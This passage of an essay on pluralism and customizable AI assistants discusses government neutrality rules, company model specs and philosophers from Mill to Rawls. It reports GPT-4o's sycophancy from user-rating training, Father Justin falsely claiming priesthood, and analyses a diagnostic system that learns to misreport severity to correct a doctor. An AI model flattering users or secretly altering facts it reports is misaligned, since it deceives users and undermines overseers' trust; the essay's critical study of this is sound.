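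Pluralists can welcome the order's exception for slants that users request. A federal economist may, for example, ask for a socialist critique of a housing program and get one. The order restricts hidden slants, much as OpenAI's rulebook is meant to do. A company can also meet the neutrality requirement by being open about its model's judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

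But the order also specifies what counts as ideology. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Reasonable Americans disagree about how much systemic racism explains, for example, the gap in home ownership between Black and White families. An assistant that avoided the concept would favor one side of that disagreement, and a later president could write a different list.

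The White House budget office issued the main guidance that December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to obtain each model's usage policy, a summary of its training and risks, and a way for users to send feedback to the vendor. They could also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to give their employees a way to report outputs that violated the principles. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

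The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, then spent much of 2026 rewriting a contract clause on language models. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the clause's first two drafts. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden dogma and barred models from refusing requests because of a company's own policies. The June draft dropped both provisions but strengthened the duty of neutrality by requiring contractors to ensure that a model complied, rather than only to make commercial efforts.

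The final clause, issued on September 28, was much milder. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it replaced the earlier principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments was mostly gone. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found some earlier commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The clause took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment.

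Federal employees can report answers they dislike, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The order affects other people only if they use a government chatbot or if companies change their public products to suit the government.

A state's rule for the assistants it buys doesn't apply to the ones its citizens use. The government has to choose some default for the assistants it uses on the public's behalf, and Rawls would have wanted those assistants to avoid comprehensive doctrines. In a sense, the government is a very large user customizing its own assistants. The risk is that a company might find it cheaper to give everyone the government's version. None of these accounts shows that this has happened, and it need not happen, because a vendor can add instructions to the government's copy without changing anyone else's.

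The case therefore gives the pluralists only limited support. It shows how easily those who demand neutrality can also define it. But the definition changed publicly and repeatedly within a few months, after companies and other commenters objected.

### A company's update for everyone

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the assistant became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

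OpenAI published a detailed explanation on May 2. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests had good results and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

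Users could write custom instructions asking for blunt criticism, but they couldn't restore the earlier version themselves. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so one company's decision changed the tone of a huge amount of advice over a weekend. OpenAI concluded, as pluralists would, that no single default could suit so many people, and it promised users a choice of personalities.

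The speed of the correction supports the opposite conclusion. So many people encountered the flattery at once that they could post and compare examples and see that the product had changed. If the same fault had developed in a hundred separately customized assistants, each with a few thousand users, many of those users would have had no way to tell flattery from sincere praise.

The source of the error is also awkward for the pluralists, because the flattery came partly from giving users more of what they rated highly. Companies competing to sell customized assistants would be tempted to do the same, and their customers might reward them for it. Although the update was uniform, it did not give everyone the same opinions, because an assistant that agrees with each user produces divergence.

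Public scrutiny works best on obvious mistakes. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the tool's slant, and a similar slant in a default might go unnoticed for years, even with a billion users.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. A few lines of text were enough to cause this, and users had no setting that would remove them.

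Grok's replies were public, so people noticed the change within hours. xAI promised to review future changes more carefully and began publishing the bot's prompts so that outsiders could check them. The incident supports the pluralists' worry about how much power a central default gives to whoever can edit it. It also suggests that publishing a default's instructions may be an easier way to protect users than asking each of them to write their own.

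### An assistant for one faith

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organization that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared on screen as a priest. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest and had offered them absolution, which Catholics believe only a priest can give. Within days the organization removed the character's title and clerical collar and presented it as Justin, a lay theologian.

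Catholic Answers decided what its assistant, Father Justin, would teach. Users could choose whether to consult it but couldn't change its doctrine, though their complaints did change the character it played. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users consent to from goals imposed on them by others. Father Justin compares well with the GPT-4o update by that standard, because its users knew they would get Catholic answers, whereas ChatGPT's users hadn't asked to be flattered.

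The case gives some support to divergence. A Catholic who finds a standard assistant too secular has an alternative, and a mistake about confession affects only the people who use this product. The organization could also correct the mistake without waiting for a company that serves the whole world.

An assistant built for one faith can still be a uniform default, though for fewer people. Lang mentions Father Justin as an example of a specialized chatbot. He calls advisers with a built-in creed "static proselytizers" because he expects their designers to block further training on users' conversations to keep the doctrine from drifting.

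Lang also points out that even devoted followers of a creed usually disagree with parts of it. Catholics argue among themselves about immigration, the liturgy and how a parish should treat divorced members. If most of them took those questions to the Catholic Answers chatbot, its staff's interpretation could replace much of that argument, even though Catholic Answers is only one organization within the Church. Other Catholic assistants would help if they didn't all rely on the same texts and base model.

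A specialized assistant may also sound more authoritative than it is. Lang discusses DigiDan, a model trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers often mistook its answers for Dennett's own. An answer can match a thinker's style and vocabulary but still say something the thinker would have rejected, and a believer who isn't a theologian may find such an error hard to detect.

How serious this is depends on what else the user hears. Agnes can ask a Catholic assistant about her father's care and then talk to her priest, her sister and Lena, and she can close the program if its advice seems wrong. A student whose school requires the same assistant for every class has much less freedom to do either, even though the school chose it in the name of diversity.

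## Where pluralists draw the limits

The pluralists in this dispute all think an assistant should have some constraints that users cannot remove by customizing it. They disagree about what those constraints should be, mostly because they have different reasons for welcoming divergence.

### Harm to others, and children

Mill allowed society to use force against an adult only "to prevent harm to others", never merely for the adult's own good. He didn't think someone who loses a fair competition for a job is harmed in this sense, because the winner hasn't violated any interest that society treats as a right. So an assistant that helps a young man find arguments for leaving his mother's church may grieve her without harming her in Mill's sense, but it does harm her if it helps him steal from her.

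Mill's example of the corn dealers shows why limits on speech are harder to draw. He thought anyone should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Suppose a user sets his assistant to argue that shopkeepers are robbing his neighborhood. He might ask it for a leaflet, or for messages to a crowd already gathered outside a shop. A rule about the outlook itself would treat these requests alike, so it would either block the leaflet or allow the messages. Mill's principle therefore works better as a limit on particular requests than as a list of forbidden settings.

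Mill excluded children from the principle and let the law set the age at which it begins to apply. He also excluded whole peoples he considered backward, an exclusion that liberals now reject. He still wanted to limit parents' power over their children. He complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him, and he wanted the state to make sure that every child got an education. But he opposed a general state education because it would mold people to be alike. As a compromise, he proposed public examinations. On religion and politics, these would test only whether a child knew who held which opinion and on what grounds.

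By that standard, a father could have his daughter's homework assistant teach from within his faith, provided that she also learned what other people believe and why. The case is harder when she is seventeen and asks the assistant whether she has to keep going to church. She may be as capable of judging as she will be at eighteen, but Mill draws the line by age, and by then the assistant may have been answering her questions for ten years.

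### Doctrines that deny equal standing

Rawls called a doctrine unreasonable if it would deny other people the basic rights of citizens. He expected such doctrines to exist permanently and thought a free society had the practical task of containing them, "like war and disease". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that an intolerant sect can't complain if others refuse it a freedom it would refuse them, but that they may restrict it only when they have good reason to believe that their own security, or free institutions, are in danger. He later argued that even advocacy of revolution should remain legal short of a constitutional crisis.

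Rawls's limit therefore restricts what a user can demand of other people more than what she may do herself. Nobody owes a racist an assistant that argues for racism, but the state ordinarily shouldn't stop her from training one.

It is harder to place a church that accepts women's equal rights as citizens but teaches that wives should obey their husbands at home. Rawls allowed religious families to divide their roles unequally, as long as they did so voluntarily and the law protected everyone's basic rights. By that standard, an assistant set to this church's teaching could tell a wife to accept her husband's decision about moving house, but not that she has no right to vote or to divorce him. The difficulty comes when she asks whether to take a job he opposes, and the wages would give her the means to leave him. Advice to obey him wouldn't deny her any right, but following it would make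 her right to divorce him much harder to use.

### A real power to leave

Galston would protect a community like this church only if its members can actually leave, and he lists four conditions for that. Members must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and similar psychological coercion, and be able to take part effectively in at least one other way of life.

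The political theorist Chandran Kukathas requires less of associations. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a sea of islands, each an association that runs its own affairs. Members must be free to leave and have a wider society willing to take them in, but the association need not prepare them to leave. In his view, members aren't unfree just because they would lose a lot by leaving. He fears that a state with the power to correct how every community treats its members would impose its own view of justice on all communities.

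*Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) shows the difference. A colony of Hutterites, Christians who own their property in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the assets they had worked for, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused. That result is compatible with Kukathas's theory because the men were free to live elsewhere. It is troubling under Galston's condition of fitness because people who have spent their working lives in a colony and leave with nothing may not be able to start again.

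Suppose a secluded colony trains its own assistant, which members use for letters, farm accounts and religious questions. For Kukathas, it is enough that members can leave the colony. Galston's conditions would require the assistant to answer truthfully when a member asks how people live in the nearest town, and perhaps to let her take her records if she leaves. Galston's account suits assistants better, because an assistant that answers most of a person's questions can affect whether she ever learns that she has somewhere else to go. But requiring the assistant to describe the outside world fairly would make the colony less secluded than the one some members chose.

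### Facts and values

Mill proposed public examinations that would test whether students knew what people believe without requiring them to believe it, and Rawls let public argument rely on uncontroversial science. Both ideas support letting users choose what an assistant treats as important but not what it reports as true. A Catholic assistant may tell a couple that contraception is wrong, but not that condoms don't prevent pregnancy. Mill's interest in experiments in living also supports this limit, since people can't learn much from the results of a choice if they were misinformed about it.

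The boundary between factual and religious questions is sometimes unclear. A family whose assistant answers from Orthodox Jewish teaching might ask it whether their grandfather has died. He is on a ventilator and his brain has permanently stopped working. Most doctors would call him dead, but some rabbis hold that he is alive while his heart beats, and New Jersey law stops doctors from declaring death on brain criteria if that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Doctors can establish that he will never wake, but whether he has died depends partly on what death is. An honest assistant could report the medical finding, the local law and the religious judgment, and say which is which.

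Leibo and colleagues have doubts about separating local convictions from shared ones, so they would distrust even this division. They note that a community may punish people for breaking a pointless rule just as it does for breaking one that cooperation depends on. That is a good reason to be modest about moral rules, but a much weaker reason to doubt a finding about the grandfather's brain, which doctors from any tradition can check.

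### Who sets the bounds

A practical scheme must specify who enforces such limits. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, with lower tiers unable to override higher ones.

| Tier | Who fixes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bounds | Lawmakers, under national law or international rights agreements | Severely harmful content, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material |
| Organizational bounds | Each company or developer community | Lawful but risky or disputed uses, such as far-left or far-right personas |
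| Personalization | The user | Everything left over, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers |

The tiers are meant to keep restrictions proportionate, with the strictest rules applying to the gravest harms. Kirk and colleagues expect the organizational bounds to differ between developers. One might allow "anti-woke" jokes and extreme political values while another permits only centrist positions, and a user who found one too strict could try the other.

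Most moral disputes about customization would fall in this middle tier, where companies set their own policies. That suits pluralists as long as companies choose differently. If all the large ones adopt the same cautious policy for commercial reasons, the scheme has no remedy. The legal tier has a similar weakness, since China's requirement of socialist values would fit there as easily as a ban on inciting genocide. International rights agreements could in principle limit such a law, but they do little against a government that ignores them.

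The scheme therefore specifies who decides but not what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues discuss each philosopher in only a sentence or so. They suggest that Rawls might accept personalized political representation if it did not threaten the stability of society. But Rawls wanted citizens to support that stability for moral reasons, so a calm society that had taken the vote from a small minority would not have satisfied him.

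### Correcting a user without telling her

These limits work openly, through refusals or rules, but an assistant that adapts to its user can also learn to work around her. Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* that this will often happen when someone judges the user and the system by a goal she doesn't fully share.

Their example is a doctor who works with a diagnostic system. The system's training rewards accurate diagnoses, but the doctor also enjoys unusual surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are. A simplified version shows what the system learns. Let $t$ be the true severity of an illness on a ten-point scale, $r$ the severity the system reports, and $b$ the amount the doctor adds. Her final judgment is $r+b$. The system earns most when that equals $t$, so its best report is

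$$r=t-b.$$

If the illness has a severity of 6 and the doctor adds 2 to whatever the system reports, the system does best by falsely reporting 4, because she then reaches the correct diagnosis. This deception can arise without anyone programming it. A system could avoid it by learning to pursue exactly the doctor's goals, but Swaminathan and Danks think inferences about people's values are too noisy for that. In this case, it would also mean helping her operate on people who don't need surgery.

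They hold that designers may build in such compensation when five conditions are met together:

1. Good evidence shows that the user's values harm certain people, who may include the user.
2. There is reason to believe that those people, if reasonable, would consent if told in advance.
3. The goal that the system protects matters much more than the user's goal and is achievable.
4. The system compensates no more than it must.
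5. The system actively reduces the bad effects of compensating.

Swaminathan and Danks present these as sufficient conditions, so other cases might also be permissible. A patient would very likely consent to having a surgeon's exaggeration corrected. Swaminathan and Danks add that nobody should deceive a user if another method would work, though they think the alternatives have often failed to reduce bias.

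They also describe how hidden correction can go wrong. The doctor sees fewer interesting operations than she expected and starts adding 3 points instead of 2, so the system lowers its report from 4 to 3. Each keeps adjusting to the other until she notices. She may then stop trusting the system even when it is right. A colleague who reads the same report but adds no points would undertreat the patient.

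Pluralists object more to an assistant's secrecy than to its disagreement with the user. Suppose Agnes's assistant thinks she underrates her father's risk of falling, so it inflates the figures to persuade her to choose a nursing home. She would believe she had weighed her faith against the facts when the assistant had altered them. She couldn't learn from the result, and neither could Lena. The assistant could tell Agnes the true figures and say it thinks she is too hopeful, so the deception fails the requirement that it be a last resort. Unlike a secret correction, an open refusal also leaves the user free to look elsewhere.

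### A floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, rule out such deception entirely. They want every assistant to aim at competence, meaning solving the user's problem, within three constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The assistant looks for the most useful answer that satisfies the constraints, and refuses if there is none. It may not trade even a little honesty for a better outcome. Kazeev and Phan see flattery and the well-meant lie as the same fault because both deceive, whether to win approval or to produce a good result.

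Pluralists apply the constraints somewhat flexibly. An assistant may help a salesman write a persuasive pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires the assistant to leave something out, as with the European right to have search results removed, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires it to assert a falsehood, no answer meets the minimum standard, and the company has to obey the law or leave the country.

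Kazeev and Phan want a great deal of variety above the floor. They think an assistant should adapt to local language and manners, and adapt its advice on real tradeoffs, such as growth against conservation, or how much older people should depend on their families. They reject adapting to values that breach the floor. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. An assistant that treated *wasta* as a local custom and helped each user manage it would entrench a practice that many of the same people would like to escape.

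Critics reply that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law are themselves the values of one culture, the modern West. Leibo and colleagues put this objection in theoretical terms, using the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" moralities, the detailed codes of particular communities, and "thin" principles, such as fairness, that supposedly hold everywhere. In their view, anyone who writes thin principles into an AI system brings in assumptions from a thick morality. They do not conclude, however, that everything is permissible.

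Kazeev and Phan concede that their defense comes from a tradition, but they argue that the values in the floor can be checked against something other than a population's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own probabilities, and lawfulness against the predictability of legal institutions. They think views about gender roles have no such outside check.

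This reply works well for accuracy, since a forecast of rain is right or wrong in both Cairo and Chicago. It works less well for competence, because someone has to choose which results count, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user. The larger problem is that the four standards don't include a commitment to people's equal standing. Kazeev and Phan want assistants not to endorse caste segregation or wife-beating. But a preference for segregation is not a factual error, an assistant can express it honestly, and some governments have written segregation into law and enforced it predictably. Such enforcement counts as lawful under their definition, which considers how predictably officials apply rules, whatever the rules contain. To exclude segregation reliably, they need to add the commitment to equal standing, which is a moral commitment like Rawls's that no instrument can measure.

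### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

For most users, the company's written rules set the limits on customization. OpenAI and Anthropic both rank their own limits above users' instructions, though OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of its rulebook as open to change. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarizes the company's policy on politics as objectivity by default, with the user in control.

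The two companies differ more about honesty. OpenAI lets users change even truthfulness by explicit instruction. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule for anything Claude sincerely asserts, though a user may still ask for a one-sided essay or a fictional character, because neither is a sincere assertion. A user can have Claude argue that vaccines are dangerous as an exercise, for example, but can't set it to assert this as its own view. Anthropic's rule is closer to the limit on factual claims that Mill and Rawls support.

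Anthropic's constitution also protects users from the businesses that deploy Claude. They may not have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Claude must also be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere, which gives them a small version of Galston's right to leave.

Both companies can rewrite their own limits. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* observes that since OpenAI moved its fixed rules inside the order of authority in 2025, whoever controls the top level can change all the others. The limits also serve mixed purposes. OpenAI's three stated goals for its rulebook are to empower users, prevent serious harm, and keep the company's "license to operate". A limit that serves the last goal may protect OpenAI from angry governments or customers without protecting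 anyone from harm.

A company can make its limits on customization less arbitrary by consulting the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people's values differ. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rulebook. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed mostly about the limits on speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

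The 80 percent figure makes the rulebook look somewhat better than it is. The ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the rules. The participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. They judged each answer without discussing it with anyone or considering the effects of millions of people getting the same one.

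OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, but not the one most relevant to customization. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that the company declined to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups because it worried about persuasion on a massive scale. The rulebook allows political content for a broad audience, and one of the principles OpenAI tested in the survey was a ban on helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views".

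Mill's principle supports the refusal, since the people a campaign targets haven't chosen the assistant that writes to them. The case is different when a woman asks her own assistant to argue as a socialist, because she requested the political content made for her. But OpenAI also said that public proposals were less likely to succeed the higher they reached in the order of authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can change.

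### One request against every limit

Suppose that a user named Victor asks for an assistant that always argues that one religious group should lose the vote.

Mill would let Victor have the assistant for his own use, though he would think him foolish to want one that always argues one side. In 1857 a government official claimed that only Christians were entitled to toleration. Mill called the speech an "imbecile display" in *On Liberty*, but he didn't ask anyone to silence the official. Losing the vote would seriously harm the group, but Victor doesn't take away anyone's vote by arguing in his kitchen. Mill's protection wouldn't extend to using the assistant to stir up a crowd outside a polling station or giving it to his ten-year-old son.

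For Rawls, Victor's doctrine is clearly unreasonable. Victor has no valid complaint if a default slants against his outlook, and no company owes him a different setting. But the state should let him train an open model himself unless his movement endangers free institutions.

The right to leave doesn't help here. Victor can drop his assistant whenever he likes, but the people he wants to disenfranchise never joined any community of his. The limit on factual claims helps a little. It forbids the assistant from inventing crime statistics and requires a true answer if he asks whether members of the group vote as a bloc, even when that answer weakens his case. But it doesn't forbid the conclusion that they should be disenfranchised, because that is a claim about what ought to happen.

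Under the three tiers, whether Victor gets help depends on where he lives and which company he asks. American law protects advocacy against women's rights, while some European incitement laws might cover its harsher forms. A company could still refuse him, and Kirk and colleagues would probably approve, since they count adapting a model to debate against women's rights on a user's behalf as malicious use.

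An assistant could also pretend to comply while giving Victor deliberately weak arguments. The group's members might well consent to that, and their votes matter more than his wish for a loyal debater. But openly refusing would protect them as well or better, so Swaminathan and Danks's conditions don't justify the trick.

Kazeev and Phan would surely want to refuse, but their four standards don't clearly justify refusal, because Victor can argue for a lawful constitutional amendment without making any false statements. OpenAI writes in its rulebook that its models "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the best case for views it doesn't hold. Either assistant might therefore write Victor one essay, perhaps with the opposing case attached. A permanent persona built to exclude a religious group is more likely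 to violate each company's rules on hateful or discriminatory content, but that would depend on the particular request, and two versions of the same model might judge it differently.

Of these limits, only a commitment to equal citizenship gives a direct reason to refuse Victor's setting itself. Pluralists who want their minimum limits to rule it out must explicitly include that commitment.

### How a floor becomes a default

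Few pluralists would object to adding equal voting rights to the floor, but there are also good arguments for the next additions. Kazeev and Phan point out that well over two billion adults live in populations whose majorities reject homosexuality, and they think an assistant that adapted to those majorities would do serious wrong. They may be right. But if the floor covers homosexuality, every assistant will have to give the same answer on a question that matters greatly to billions of people, and the company can't truthfully call that answer neutral.

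Such a floor is in one respect worse than the uniform default that pluralists set out to replace, because users can change a default, but a mistake in the floor affects everyone and they cannot turn it off. Floors also tend to grow, since companies get blamed for permitting something hateful but rarely for forbidding something harmless. Kazeev and Phan, evidently joking, refuse to tolerate one local custom, the use of imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense", but other authors will have exemptions they mean seriously.

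Laukkonen and colleagues ask who chose an assistant's goal. That test works when the user is the only person affected, but it doesn't help when a father asks his assistant how hard he may smack his son. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child, and it is still lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Under a narrow floor, the assistant would tell him the law and the evidence of harm and then answer from the outlook he has chosen, while under a wider one it would refuse.

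How much Mill's principle rules out depends on what counts as harm, though it may look like the narrowest limit available. When a father asks an assistant about smacking his son, the boy is another person, so the assistant shouldn't help if a smack harms him. If a smack is ordinary discipline, the father may decide. Parents disagree about which it is, and how strict to be with a child is among the questions pluralists least want one company to answer for everybody.
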